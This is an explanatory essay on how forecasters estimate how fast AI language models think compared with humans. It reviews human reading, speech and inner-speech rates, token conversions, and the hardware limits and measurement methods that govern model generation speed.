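# Estimating how fast AI systems think relative to humans

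## What is being compared when an AI is said to think faster

Forecasts about artificial intelligence often include a figure for how fast an AI system thinks compared with a person. These systems are mostly large language models, programs that read text and write more of it piece by piece. The figure is usually the rate at which a model produces text divided by some rate at which people read, speak or think. A related figure is the number of human workers that a company's whole stock of AI chips could match. Forecasters use both to predict how quickly AI systems might take over AI research, and other writers use them to estimate how much labour AI could add to the economy.

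The best-known figure comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a future system running as millions of copies that "absorb information and generate actions at roughly 10x-100x human speed". He repeated the passage in January 2026, and Fortune (2026) spread the claim further, telling readers to expect millions of AI instances, each running at superhuman speed.

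The claim that an AI thinks faster than a human could be about how fast one copy produces text, how much all the copies produce together, or how soon a given job gets done. These measures can differ by a factor of hundreds, and people switch between them without noticing. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writes that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans" and then, in the same sentence, that they would take ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. Both could be true if "hundreds" describes raw text speed and "ten" describes speed once waiting time is included, but he doesn't say so.

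*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain, makes all three comparisons in one paragraph. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of an AI coder, which the scenario equates with 50,000 of the best human coders, each working 30 times faster than normal. The company's algorithmic progress then goes 4 times faster. The figures are therefore 30 for the speed of each worker, 1.5 million normal-speed coders (50,000 times 30) for the size of the workforce, and 4 for the gain in how soon results arrive. All of these are forecasts, not measurements, but using the 30 to describe the gain in progress would still overstate the scenario's conclusion more than sevenfold.

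### Following one request through a model

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word by the usual rule of thumb. A 300-word page is therefore about 400 tokens. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers of the model, and it normally produces one new token.

Suppose a user gives a model a 400-token page and wants a 400-token reply. The model can read the whole page in a single forward pass, a stage called prefill. Writing the reply, called decoding, takes 400 forward passes, one after another, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. At 50 tokens per second, decoding takes 8 seconds. Reading is much faster than writing (Amodei's rough figures are a couple of seconds to read a page and perhaps 20 to write one), so even the same model on the same chips has different speed multiples for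 reading and writing.

Many current models also write reasoning tokens to work through the problem before starting the answer. If the model in the example writes 2,000 of them first, the user waits an extra 40 seconds. According to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour.

A copy is one running instance of a model working on its own stream of text, and many copies can share a chip. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, imagines 1,000 specialised 2027 chips, each holding one loaded model that serves 440 separate requests at the same time (a batch size of 440). That makes 440,000 copies. Each produces 45 tokens per second, which is the speed a customer talking to it sees. This is its serial speed, the rate of a single stream in which every token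 depends on the ones before it. Together the copies produce about 19.8 million tokens per second, which is the fleet's aggregate throughput.

Elapsed time is clock time from the start of a task to an accepted result, including waiting, retries and checking. Suppose a programmer fixes a bug in an hour, spending 40 minutes thinking and typing and 20 minutes on two runs of a test suite. A copy of the programmer that does the thinking and typing in 2 minutes is 20 times faster at that part. It still has to run the tests twice, so it finishes in 22 minutes and is 2.7 times faster by elapsed time. A copy that thought and typed instantly would still need 20 minutes for the tests, so it would be only 3 times faster.

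### The calculation in general form

Nearly every published figure comes from one of two divisions:

speed multiple = AI rate ÷ human rate

human-equivalent workers = output of the fleet ÷ output of one person over the same period

Suppose a person thinks at 10 tokens per second for an 8-hour day, or 288,000 tokens. An AI copy with a serial speed of 50 tokens per second then has a speed multiple of 5. A thousand such copies running around the clock produce 4.32 billion tokens a day. Dividing that by 288,000 gives 15,000 human-equivalent workers.

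The 15,000 is the product of 1,000 copies, a speed multiple of 5, and a factor of 3 because the machines work 24 hours and the person works 8. That last factor is unrelated to thinking speed but is easily mistaken for it. OpenAI has published a ratio of about 3.1 agent workdays per human workday among its own staff. Tunguz, an investor who writes about the industry, interprets this as one engineer supervising three shifts of machine runtime, and warns against reading it as thinking that is three times better. The ratio measures how long the software ran. If the software ran at half the speed and each job took twice as long, the ratio would stay the same or even rise.

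Both formulas divide by the human rate, so any error in that rate directly affects the result. Halving the estimated human rate doubles both the speed multiple and the number of workers, even though the machines haven't changed.

### A thousand slow copies or ten fast ones

If the person still works at 10 tokens per second, a fleet of 1,000 copies at human speed produces 10,000 tokens per second. So does a fleet of 10 copies at 100 times human speed, or 1,000 tokens per second each. By the second formula, both fleets equal 1,000 people for as long as they run, but they can do quite different things with that output. In the table below, a day is an 8-hour working day, and every copy needs as many tokens as the person would.

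| Job | 1,000 copies at human speed | 10 copies at 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unrelated jobs of one day each | All finish at the end of day 1 | First ten finish after 4.8 minutes, last ten at the end of day 1 |
| One job of 100 steps, each a day's work that needs the step before | 100 days | 1 day |
| 100 experiments in sequence, each with a day of thought and then a day in an incubator | 200 days | 101 days |
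| 1,000 phone calls of one hour, all at ten o'clock | All 1,000 | 10, one per copy |

The chain of 100 steps is where speed pays. The slow fleet puts one copy on it and has no use for the other 999, since nobody can begin step 40 before step 39 is done. The fast fleet finishes the same day with nine copies free for other chains. No number of additional slow copies would close that gap. (Splitting each step among several copies might help somewhat, if the step happens to divide.)

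A hundredfold gain in thinking speed cuts the elapsed time by less than half, because the cells in the incubator grow no faster. Amodei makes the same point about biology, where experiments often have to follow one another. He also thinks that many of the field's major discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on each other, so researchers could pursue them in parallel. If he is right, a large fleet of slow AIs would do nearly as well across the field as a small fleet of fast ones, though any single line of experiments would still be slow.

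The slow fleet is clearly better for the phone calls if each copy can attend to only one caller. But a copy that runs 100 times faster than a person is idle for much of a conversation, so an operator could have it switch among 100 callers. Fast copies can replace the slow fleet in this way, but no schedule can make a thousand slow copies run as a single fast one.

Speeding up each copy reduces the fleet's total throughput, so the fast fleet is not always the better one to own. In Dean's forecast, the same 1,000 chips could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The second option makes each copy 30 times faster but cuts total throughput from 19.8 million tokens per second to 1.35 million, a loss of more than 90%. The chips' owner has to decide whether the work is sequential enough to justify that loss.

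### Who uses the figures

People who forecast takeoff, the period in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, consider speed and the number of copies together because they want to know how much research a company could do once AI systems can do research. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* infers from Amodei's description, which combines a high bar for ability with many copies running at fairly high speed, that such a system could automate AI research fully or almost fully. A mistake in the speed figure would also affect the forecast of how quickly the next system arrives.

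The same forecasts also use estimates of how many AI researchers a laboratory could run. Dean's central guess for the leading company in 2027 is around 300,000 copies, running at about 20 times human thinking speed on 6% of the company's computing power. He rightly gives the number of copies and their speed separately, because 300,000 copies at 20 times human speed and 6 million at human speed give the same product but have very different uses, as the chain of 100 steps shows.

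Estimates of labour supply mostly ignore serial speed. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million human-equivalent workers in 2025 on tasks that AI systems can already do, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI acknowledges in a note that it glossed over how fast the systems run. That is defensible for a count of workers, because if a million invoices need checking, it matters little whether many slow copies or a few fast ones check them.

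The denominator, the amount of output equated with one person's work, is a bigger problem here. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates 6.8 million AI workers for the whole world in early 2026, slightly fewer than Epoch AI's central estimate for one company the year before. The two use different units. One of Epoch AI's methods equates a person with 240,000 tokens per working day, while 01.me allots each digital employee 57.6 million output tokens per 160-hour month, or 2.88 million per day, which is 12 times as many. This is exactly 100 tokens per second of working time, a plausible speed for a model but far above any usual figure for a person. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* applies the same kind of unit to electricity demand, using a benchmark from the low millions to the low tens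 of millions of tokens per human workday. The post describes the number of tokens per unit of useful work as a less measured variable, which seems too mild given that the whole forecast scales with it.

### Stand-ins for thinking

Researchers cannot measure thinking speed directly in people or machines, so every estimate uses a stand-in. They can measure how many words a person reads or speaks per minute, how many tokens a model writes per second, and how long each takes to complete a task. The choice of measure matters because evidence from real tasks suggests that a token of model output and a token's worth of human thought differ in how much work they do.

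Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 tokens a day gives a person 30,000 tokens of thought per hour, or a little over 8 per second. On the hour-long software tasks, GPT-5 used between 3 and 33 times as many tokens as the person's 30,000. Suppose one copy writes all those tokens in sequence at an illustrative speed of 50 per second. Its speed multiple is 6 if we compare tokens per second. But it would take 33 minutes on the tasks that used the fewest tokens and more than five and a half hours on those that used the most, so in elapsed time it ranges from nearly twice as fast as the person to more than five times slower. It would finish sooner if it read some of the tokens instead of writing them. GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens for translation than a person's thinking time would suggest, as Epoch AI points out, so a single exchange rate between tokens and thoughts can't be right for both kinds of work.

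Tokens may also become a worse stand-in for thinking as models change. *AI 2027* describes a design in which a model passes its internal state back to its own early layers, so it can reason without writing each step down. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 16.6 bits of information, and *AI 2027* estimates that the internal state could carry over 1,000 times more. It reports no known use of this design in leading companies' main models at the time of writing. Counting such a model's tokens per second would miss most of its thinking.

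Human time is the other common yardstick, and it avoids the exchange rate. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* sorts requests to Codex, the company's coding agent, by how long a person would have needed to do the work. By May 2026, 80.6% of the individual users in its sample had made at least one request that OpenAI estimated would take a person over 30 minutes. These estimates measure the size of the job but not how long Codex took, so calculating a speed multiple also requires timing Codex and counting the minutes a person spends checking and repairing the result.

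## Choosing a human rate to compare with

People don't produce tokens, so estimates of how much faster AI systems think have to use a human rate from psychology, such as how many words per minute people read, speak, type or say silently to themselves. Published rates range from about 52 to more than 4,000 words per minute, a factor of about 80.

### Reading and listening

Silent reading has by far the best evidence. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults reading English averaged 238 words per minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. The longer words in non-fiction can account for the difference. Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words per minute.

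Many writers still use an older figure of 300 words per minute, which Brysbaert traces to studies that overstated reading speed. Tinker, an early twentieth-century psychologist, gave students 105 seconds to read 30-word paragraphs at primary-school level, and they averaged 309 words per minute. A much-cited table by the eye-movement researcher Keith Rayner averages 308, but its ten readers closely match ten undergraduates he had tested at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A ten-minute test with college-level paragraphs gave 212. Reading a technical paper is more like the college-level test, so even 238 may be too high for a researcher doing so.

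The rate also depends on why someone is reading. Carver, another reading researcher, put memorising at 138 words per minute, studying for a test at 200, ordinary reading at 300, skimming at 450 and scanning for particular words at 650. The figure of 300 for ordinary reading looks too high given Brysbaert's average, but someone who has to remember a contract surely reads it more slowly than someone who wants the gist.

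The eyes partly limit how fast people can read. By a rough calculation that Brysbaert takes from Seidenberg, a reader's eyes stop about four times per second and take in about seven letters clearly at each stop. That gives 1,680 letters per minute, or 280 words if a word and its space take up six characters. Flashing the words one at a time on the same spot removes the need for eye movements, but according to *Does reading speed matter?*, the fastest confirmed rate with comprehension is still no more than 800 words per minute.

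Listening seems to have a similar speed limit to reading, even though it doesn't involve the eyes. Audiobook narrators speak at 140 to 180 words per minute, but people can follow faster recordings. Brysbaert cites a 1969 review in which comprehension fell slowly up to about 275 words per minute and more quickly above that. *A Lingering Question Addressed* found that people's natural reading rate was highly similar to their most efficient listening rate. If the two rates are that similar, the bottleneck is probably understanding language, and the reading rate is a fair measure of how quickly people take in what others have written. The evidence on listening is mixed, though. In one experiment, any speed-up reduced comprehension of a formal lecture.

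### Speaking and typing

People produce words more slowly than they take them in. Across 77 studies with 5,965 participants, Brysbaert found that adults read aloud at an average of 183 words per minute. For ordinary speech, 160 words per minute is a reasonable middle figure, consistent with the pace of audiobook narrators.

Typing is slower still. In the largest study, *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (2018), Dhakal and colleagues had about 168,000 volunteers copy sentences in an online test. The volunteers averaged about 52 words per minute. People who choose to take a typing test are unlikely to be a random sample, and copying a sentence is easier than composing one, so 52 is probably too high for someone writing a report from scratch.

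Typing speed is a sensible comparison when the question is how soon a finished text appears on the screen. It is a poor measure of how fast people think, because it mostly reflects how fast they move their fingers. A programmer may think for ten minutes before typing a single line.

### Inner speech

Forecasters who want a rate for thinking itself have mostly used the rate of inner speech, the silent talk that many people notice in their heads. Their number comes largely from a small part of the literature. In a 2023 forecast of what language models would be like in 2030, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt set human thinking at 380 words per minute, or about 500 tokens. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 tokens per working day equals 500 tokens per minute for eight hours.

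Steinhardt cites Korba's *The Rate of Inner Speech* (1990) but dates it to 2016. The error could send a reader to the wrong paper, because the same journal, *Perceptual and Motor Skills*, published a study of inner speech rates in 2016 whose results support a different conclusion.

Korba's participants solved verbal problems silently while electrodes recorded small muscle movements connected with speech. They then reported the words that had gone through their minds, which were fragments with much left out. The number of these words was the elliptical count. Participants then expanded the fragments into a full statement of how they had solved the problem, which gave the extended count. Korba reports that the extended count was equivalent to speaking at over 4,000 words per minute. Steinhardt gives the rates as 380 words per minute for the elliptical count and about 4,200 for the extended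 count.

Suppose a participant solves a problem in two seconds. At 380 words per minute, she reports about 13 words of inner speech. At 4,200, her written explanation has 140 words. The higher rate divides the length of an explanation she composed later by the time she took to reach the answer, and she didn't go through all 140 words in that time. If the experimenter had asked for twice as much detail, the rate would have been 8,400 words per minute, even though she had thought no faster. She may also have included steps that seemed necessary in hindsight but that she never took.

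The figure of 380 is less artificial, but it still depends on people remembering and counting fragments that lasted a moment. The muscle recordings offer some support, since muscle activity was correlated with the number of words reported. But that doesn't show the counts were right, because the correlation would be the same if everyone had reported twice as many words as they used. The correlation was also stronger when people solved simple problems quickly, the kind of thinking least relevant to a forecast about research.

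The study has become widely known through popular writing. The psychologist Charles Fernyhough wrote in Time that we can talk to ourselves in our heads around ten times faster than we speak aloud, and Curionic's *Inner speech can clock in at 4,000 words per minute*, a blog post that reprints Korba's abstract, gives the same multiple in its headline. But 4,000 words per minute is 25 times an ordinary speaking rate of 160. Korba's two counts differ by a factor of roughly ten, so the popular version may have confused speech aloud with elliptical inner speech.

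People who talk to themselves in full sentences are much slower. Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016), in *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, asked 20 adults to say the first thing that came to mind, sometimes silently and sometimes aloud, and to time themselves. Silent sentences were only slightly faster, and Netsell and colleagues attributed the difference to the time needed to move the tongue, lips and jaw when speaking aloud. Brock (2008), in *The Rate of Inner Speech*, a master's thesis with a similar design, found no significant difference between the average silent and spoken rates, and some participants were faster aloud. Both studies share some of the weakness of Korba's, because they relied on people timing their own silent speech, but neither suggests a rate near 4,000 words per minute.

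The studies seem to disagree because they measured different things. *The ConDialInt Model* (Grandchamp, Rapin and colleagues, 2019) describes inner speech as ranging from expanded to condensed. To speak aloud, a person settles on a meaning, puts it into words, plans the mouth movements and then makes them. Expanded inner speech includes every step but the last, so it takes about as long as talking. Condensed inner speech stops earlier, and at the extreme it lacks sounds and even grammar. Netsell and colleagues timed the expanded form, while Korba's participants reported something closer to the condensed form, where it isn't clear what would count as a word.

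This is a problem for Steinhardt's conversion of 380 words into 500 tokens, because the 380 words are clipped fragments, while a language model usually writes its reasoning in something closer to full sentences. If we compare the model's sentences with human sentences, the human rate is near that of speech, about 3.6 tokens per second. If we first expand the fragments into sentences, the human rate is about 93 tokens per second. A model that produces 50 tokens per second can therefore look 14 times faster than a person by the first rate or about half as fast by the second, even though the human mental activity is the same. Steinhardt recognises the problem, noting that language models are verbose, so each of their words contributes less than a human's.

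He also chose 380 because most of the other human rates he looked at fell between 300 and 400 words per minute. He put reading at 300 and listening at about 400. But Brysbaert's average for reading is 238, and the limit for comfortable listening is around 275. Using these figures moves the cluster well below 300, so the choice of 380 depends mainly on Korba.

Even a perfect measurement of inner speech would miss much of human thinking. Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey (2013) argue in *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking* that casual introspection and questionnaires misrepresent how people speak inwardly. One alternative is to interrupt people at random moments and ask what they were experiencing just then. Brouwers (2018) did this with 16 students reading short stories, some chosen because they believed they talked to themselves a lot and others because they believed they didn't. The students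 were silently narrating the text in only about 3% of the samples.

People also differ in how much inner speech they experience, which Nedergaard and Lupyan describe as ranging from nearly constant to nonexistent. They compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. The first group did worse at remembering words and judging rhymes, but how well people switched between tasks was unrelated to their inner speech. Someone with no inner voice can still hold down a job and do arithmetic, so it would be absurd to conclude from her inner speech rate of zero that any AI system thinks infinitely faster than she does. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Inner Speech* treats it as a tool that helps with attention and memory, which seems more accurate than equating it with thought.

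### Counting bits instead of words

Some researchers measure human output in bits of information instead of words. A bit is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely options. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. One of their examples is an expert typist who types 120 words per minute, which is 10 characters per second at five characters per word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

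*Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé et al., 2019) gives a higher figure for speech, about 39 bits per second, estimated from recordings of people reading the same texts aloud in 17 languages. The rates are fairly similar across languages because those spoken faster tend to carry less information per syllable. Part of the gap between 10 and 39 comes from the method. At one bit per character, speech at 160 words per minute carries only about 13 bits per second, but that rule assumes a reader who uses a long stretch of earlier text to predict what comes next. Coupé and colleagues measured how predictable each syllable was from only the one before it. With less context, syllables are harder to predict, so the measured information is higher.

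*The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, 2025) argues that the lower figure, 10 bits per second, leaves out much of what the brain does to control the body, such as the constant adjustments that keep a person upright. This is a fair criticism of the figure as a total for the brain, but it matters less for a comparison with a language model, which has no body to control.

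Bits have a worse problem as a measure of thinking, because they describe how surprising an output is, not how much work went into it. A chess player choosing among 32 equally likely legal moves produces 5 bits, whether she moves at once or thinks for half an hour. A mathematician who spends ten years finding out whether a conjecture is true may produce only one bit. Reading random digits aloud produces over 3 bits per digit and takes almost no thought.

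The approach doesn't narrow the range of speed multiples either. At one bit per character and five characters per word, a model writing 50 tokens per second produces about 190 bits per second, which is 19 times Zheng and Meister's estimate and 5 times Coupé and colleagues' estimate. If we count the full 16.6 bits a token can carry, the multiple for Zheng and Meister's estimate rises to 83.

### The rates forecasters use

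The table below divides a machine speed of 50 tokens per second by each candidate human rate, converting at four tokens for every three words. Some of the rates come from studies of people, and others are forecasters' assumptions.

| Human rate | Words per minute | Tokens per second | Speed multiple at 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing, copying sentences | 52 | 1.16 | 43 |
| Aschenbrenner's thinking rate | 75 | 1.67 | 30 |
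| Ordinary speech | 160 | 3.56 | 14 |
| Reading aloud | 183 | 4.07 | 12 |
| Silent reading, non-fiction | 238 | 5.29 | 9.5 |
| Sped-up listening, near the limit | 275 | 6.11 | 8.2 |
| Steinhardt's thinking rate, from elliptical inner speech | about 380 | 8.3 | 6 |
| Davidson's written benchmark | 450 | 10 | 5 |
| Ten words per second | 600 | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Extended inner speech | 4,200 | 93.3 | 0.54 |

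In the top row, the machine is 43 times faster than a person, while in the bottom row the same machine is about half as fast as a person. Without those two rows, the ratio still ranges from 4 to 30.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, used 100 tokens per minute as the human thinking rate in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. That is less than half the rate of ordinary speech. It is hard to defend as the speed of uninterrupted thought, though it may be a reasonable average for someone who pauses, rereads and gets stuck.

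In a written estimate, Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, set his benchmark at 10 tokens per second. In an interview he described what seems to be the same estimate, 300,000 copies of GPT-4, but with each copy producing 10 words per second. Ten words are 13.3 tokens by the usual conversion, so this slip from tokens to words raises the rate by a third. *AI 2027* uses rates in the same range, 10 to 13.3 tokens per second. The lower rate is 450 words per minute, which is Carver's rate for skimming, and the higher one is not far below his rate for scanning a page for a particular word. People can skim or scan text at those speeds, but neither is an obvious rate for careful thought. Both are also faster than the reading rate, so the speed multiples in *AI 2027* would be even higher if it had used the reading rate.

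Extended inner speech is the only rate in the table near the 100 tokens per second that 01.me assigns to a digital employee, and it is also the least reliable.

### From words to tokens

Every row depends on the conversion from words to tokens. The usual rule of four tokens for every three words comes from OpenAI. Steinhardt used it because it was the main figure he could find, but he thought three tokens for every two words, or even two tokens per word, might be more realistic.

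A human rate of 380 words per minute equals 8.4 tokens per second under the usual rule of four tokens for three words (Steinhardt's 8.3 comes from rounding 507 tokens per minute down to 500). The rate is 9.5 at three tokens for two words and 12.7 at two tokens per word. Across these three ratios, the speed multiple of a 50-token-per-second model falls from 5.9 to 5.3 to 3.9 because each token stands for less text. At two tokens per word, the model's 50 tokens make 25 words, compared with 37.5 under the usual rule.

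The right ratio of tokens to words depends on the model and the text. Each model has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and rare words and computer code usually break into more tokens than everyday prose. The best way to find the ratio is to run a sample of the human's text through the model's tokenizer, which takes a few minutes and removes an error of up to a third. This is worth doing, but the choice between typing and inner speech affects the estimate much more.

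### Eight hours or twenty-four

The length of the working day doesn't affect a speed multiple, but it matters when a forecaster converts rates into days or years of labour. A machine that runs around the clock works 3 times as many hours per day as a person with an eight-hour day. Over a year, the ratio rises to about 4.4 for a person who works 2,000 hours, because people also take weekends and holidays.

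Forecasters have made this choice differently, often without pointing it out. Steinhardt calculated that the computing power used to train GPT-3 could have produced 900 billion tokens, which he converted into about 3,400 years of human work. The conversion is correct only if the human thinks at 500 tokens per minute day and night, all year. If a working year is 2,000 hours, the same tokens equal 15,000 years of work.

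The disagreement is clearest in tokens per day. Aschenbrenner assumes a person who works a 40-hour week and produces 48,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Epoch AI's figure is 240,000 tokens. Steinhardt's is 720,000, for a person thinking 24 hours a day. The highest figure is 15 times the lowest because it assumes a thinking rate 5 times as fast and 3 times as many hours per day.

A realistic average for an eight-hour workday would be lower than Korba's rate of 380 words per minute. At that rate, a person would think more than 180,000 words in a day, about as many as in a long novel. Korba measured people while they were solving problems, and few people do that for a whole workday without a break. Using a lower average would raise the number of workers that a given fleet equals.

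### Matching the rate to the question

A person's reading speed of 238 words per minute should be compared with a model's prefill speed. The table instead divides the model's writing speed by a human reading rate to get a common yardstick, which mixes two activities. By Amodei's rough figures, his model reads a 300-word page in a couple of seconds and writes one in 20 seconds. A person needs about 76 seconds to read the page, so the model reads about 38 times faster. A typist at 52 words per minute needs nearly six minutes to write it, so the model writes about 17 times faster. Both results are within Amodei's range of 10 to 100, but that range is wide enough to include most of the table as well.

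In a conversation, the useful speed of speech is limited by how fast the listener can follow. A voice assistant could generate 50 tokens per second, but a listener can comfortably follow only about 6. Generating tokens faster than that shortens the pause before a reply, but not the time it takes to speak the reply.

None of these rates really measures thinking, so a forecaster who still needs one should use a range. A defensible range runs from 3.6 tokens per second, the rate of speech, to 13.3, the rate in the faster forecasts. By that range, a model that generates 50 tokens per second is about 4 to 14 times as fast as a person. The range should exclude the extended figure of 4,200 words per minute, because that figure measures the length of an explanation. It should also exclude the typing rate, except for work that consists of copying.

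If the goal is to estimate how many human workers an AI system equals, the useful number is how many tokens the model needs to do what one person does in a day. None of the human rates measures this.

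## Measuring how fast one copy runs and what speed costs

The other half of a speed multiple is the machine's rate, which the examples so far have mostly assumed to be 50 tokens per second. This rate is much easier to measure than a human's, since anyone with an account can time a model. But the same model can run at very different speeds depending on how its operator sets up the chips, and the faster set-ups usually produce fewer tokens in total. A forecaster therefore needs to know both how fast a model can run and how much running it that fast reduces total output.

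### Why writing is slow

A language model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers set during training. To write one token, a chip has to read the weights from its memory and do arithmetic with them, and the reading usually takes far longer. A rough ceiling on serial speed is therefore the chip's memory bandwidth (how many bytes it can read per second) divided by the bytes it must read per token.

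Steinhardt's example uses Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020 that reads 2,039 gigabytes per second. A model with 175 billion weights, the size of GPT-3, takes up 175 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Dividing gives 11.7, or about 12 forward passes per second. At two bytes per weight it would be about 6. (The model wouldn't fit on one A100, which holds 80 gigabytes, so the example only shows the scale.)

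*How fast can we perform a forward pass* works through a smaller case, a stack of 16 matrices with half a gigabyte of weights running on one A100. Reading the weights takes 330 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 1.6 microseconds, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

The chip also has to read the stored context, usually called the KV cache. This is a record of intermediate results for every earlier token, which saves the model from recomputing them at each step. In an interview about the economics of running models, Patel and Pope treat the two kinds of reading separately, because all the requests in a batch share one reading of the weights but each has its own stored context. The ceiling becomes:

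tokens per second for each copy = memory bandwidth ÷ (bytes of weights + batch size × bytes of stored context per copy)

A long conversation therefore slows a model down, and so does a large batch of long conversations.

Many current models use only some of their weights for each token. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token. For a single request, the chips could leave most of the rest unread. With hundreds of requests in a batch, different requests need different weights, so the chips read nearly all of them.

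### Batching, and why reading is fast

The chip spends its time reading weights, and each read can serve many requests. In the half-gigabyte example, serving 256 requests at once raises the time for a pass from 330 microseconds to about 400. Each copy runs slightly slower, but the chip produces around 210 times as many tokens per second. Prime Intellect, a company that works on running models across scattered computers, describes this extra throughput as "free" until the stored context fills the memory.

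By the same arithmetic, prefill can process a 256-token passage about 210 times as fast as decoding can write one. The tokens of the passage can share one reading of the weights, just as 256 requests can, so prefill takes a single pass of about 400 microseconds. Writing 256 tokens takes 256 passes of 330 microseconds each, or 84 milliseconds. In practice, the gap is smaller for short prompts because network delays and queueing for the chips add time to every request. The gap stops growing for long prompts because, once the arithmetic units are busy, doubling the text at least doubles the prefill time.

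### Making one copy faster

Splitting a model across chips can speed up a single copy, but only if the chips work at the same time. If one chip holds the first half of the layers and another holds the second half, they work in turn, and each token takes as long as before. If the operator instead splits every matrix across the chips, they all read their parts at once. In *How fast can we perform a forward pass*, spreading a layer over four A100s cuts its time from 25 microseconds to about 6.

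The chips then have to exchange results after every multiplication. This takes a microsecond or two however small the pieces are, so each further split saves less time. For Chinchilla, a 2022 model that needs 160 multiplications in a row, *How fast can we perform a forward pass* estimates a minimum of about 0.7 milliseconds per pass, or at most about 1,400 tokens per second. Similar models would need between 512 and 2,048 chips to run this way.

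Speculative decoding produces more than one token per pass. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, as if they were input. The large model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and generates the next token itself. If the small model guesses four tokens and each has an 80% chance of acceptance, a pass yields 3.4 tokens on average. The gain is large for predictable text, such as boilerplate code, and small for text that is hard to predict.

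Another approach is to buy much faster memory. Cerebras makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, with the memory next to the arithmetic units. Dean lists the current chip's bandwidth as 21,000 terabytes per second, about 5,800 times that of Nvidia's H100, and its price as $2 million to $3 million. But the chip holds only 44 gigabytes, half as much as a $40,000 H100. A 5-terabyte model, the size Dean expects for early 2027, would need 114 wafers just to hold its weights, which would cost $230 million to $340 million.

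Gwern, in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, cites a Cerebras system that ran Llama 70B, a mid-sized open model, at 1,500 tokens per second. At two bytes per weight, its memory bandwidth alone would allow about 150,000 tokens per second, so the speed is limited by arithmetic and delays between steps rather than by reading the weights. Gwern lists ways to reduce those limits too, from wiring a model's weights permanently into a chip to training models that reason in fewer steps. He guesses that a programming task that took this system 1.5 seconds could eventually take 10 milliseconds, but this depends on combining many improvements that he has not tested together.

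Diffusion language models don't have to write in order. They start with a block of blank or scrambled tokens and revise the whole block several times until it reads as text. A model that fills a 256-token block in 20 passes produces nearly 13 tokens per pass. Choosing tokens at the same time can reduce quality, because the model can't fully account for how they depend on each other. Serial speed is also harder to define for these models, because each pass depends on the previous one but produces many tokens at once.

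### Taking a reading

A sound measurement separates the speed of writing from the wait before writing begins. The steps are:

1. Record the exact model, its reasoning setting, the provider, the service tier and the date.
2. Request outputs of several lengths, on text like that of the work in question, and log when each piece arrives.
3. Take the number of tokens from the provider's usage record, which should include reasoning tokens that the user never sees.
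4. Fit a line to total time against tokens written. The slope gives the time per token, and the intercept gives the start-up delay.
5. Vary the length of the input to measure reading speed, using fresh text each time so that the provider can't reuse stored results.
6. Repeat at different hours and on different days, and report the spread as well as the median.

Suppose a 500-token reply takes 12 seconds and a 1,500-token reply takes 32. The extra 1,000 tokens took 20 seconds, so the model writes 50 tokens per second after a 2-second delay. Dividing 500 by 12 would have given 42 tokens per second, because it counts the delay as writing time.

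Steinhardt used this kind of regression in April 2023. He and a colleague asked models to count from 1 to n, for values of n from 100 to 1,900, and cut each model off after n tokens. They measured 493 tokens per minute for GPT-4, almost exactly the 500 he had chosen for a person, and 1,641 for GPT-3.5. The test suited the models of the time, but it would mislead today because counting is so predictable that speculative decoding would make it unusually fast.

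On a single A100, the largest model in the open Pythia family, with 12 billion weights at two bytes each, wrote 30 tokens per second. Its bandwidth ceiling was between 65 and 85 tokens per second, depending on the version of the chip. The smallest, with 70 million weights, wrote 530 tokens per second, about 4% of its ceiling. Small models spend most of their time on fixed delays at each layer, so the bandwidth formula can badly overstate how fast they run.

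### What distorts a reading

Reasoning tokens cause the largest errors in speed estimates. *GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, reports results for OpenAI's model of that name at its two highest reasoning settings. At the highest setting, the model writes 45 tokens per second and takes 19.2 minutes on an average task. At the next one down, it writes 47 tokens per second and takes 9.4 minutes. Multiplying speed by time gives about 52,000 tokens per task at the highest setting and 27,000 at the other, so comparing only tokens per second would miss that the highest setting takes about twice as long.

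Artificial Analysis also publishes an end-to-end response time, the number of seconds a model takes to deliver a 500-token answer, including the time it spends reasoning. Suppose a model starts after 2 seconds, then writes 2,000 reasoning tokens and a 500-token answer at 45 tokens per second. The user waits 58 seconds and receives an average of fewer than 9 answer tokens per second. The model's generation speed is more than 5 times Steinhardt's human rate, but its answer speed is about equal to that rate. It is reasonable to compare all of the model's tokens with a rate of human thought, or the answer alone with the rate at which a person writes finished prose, but not to mix the two.

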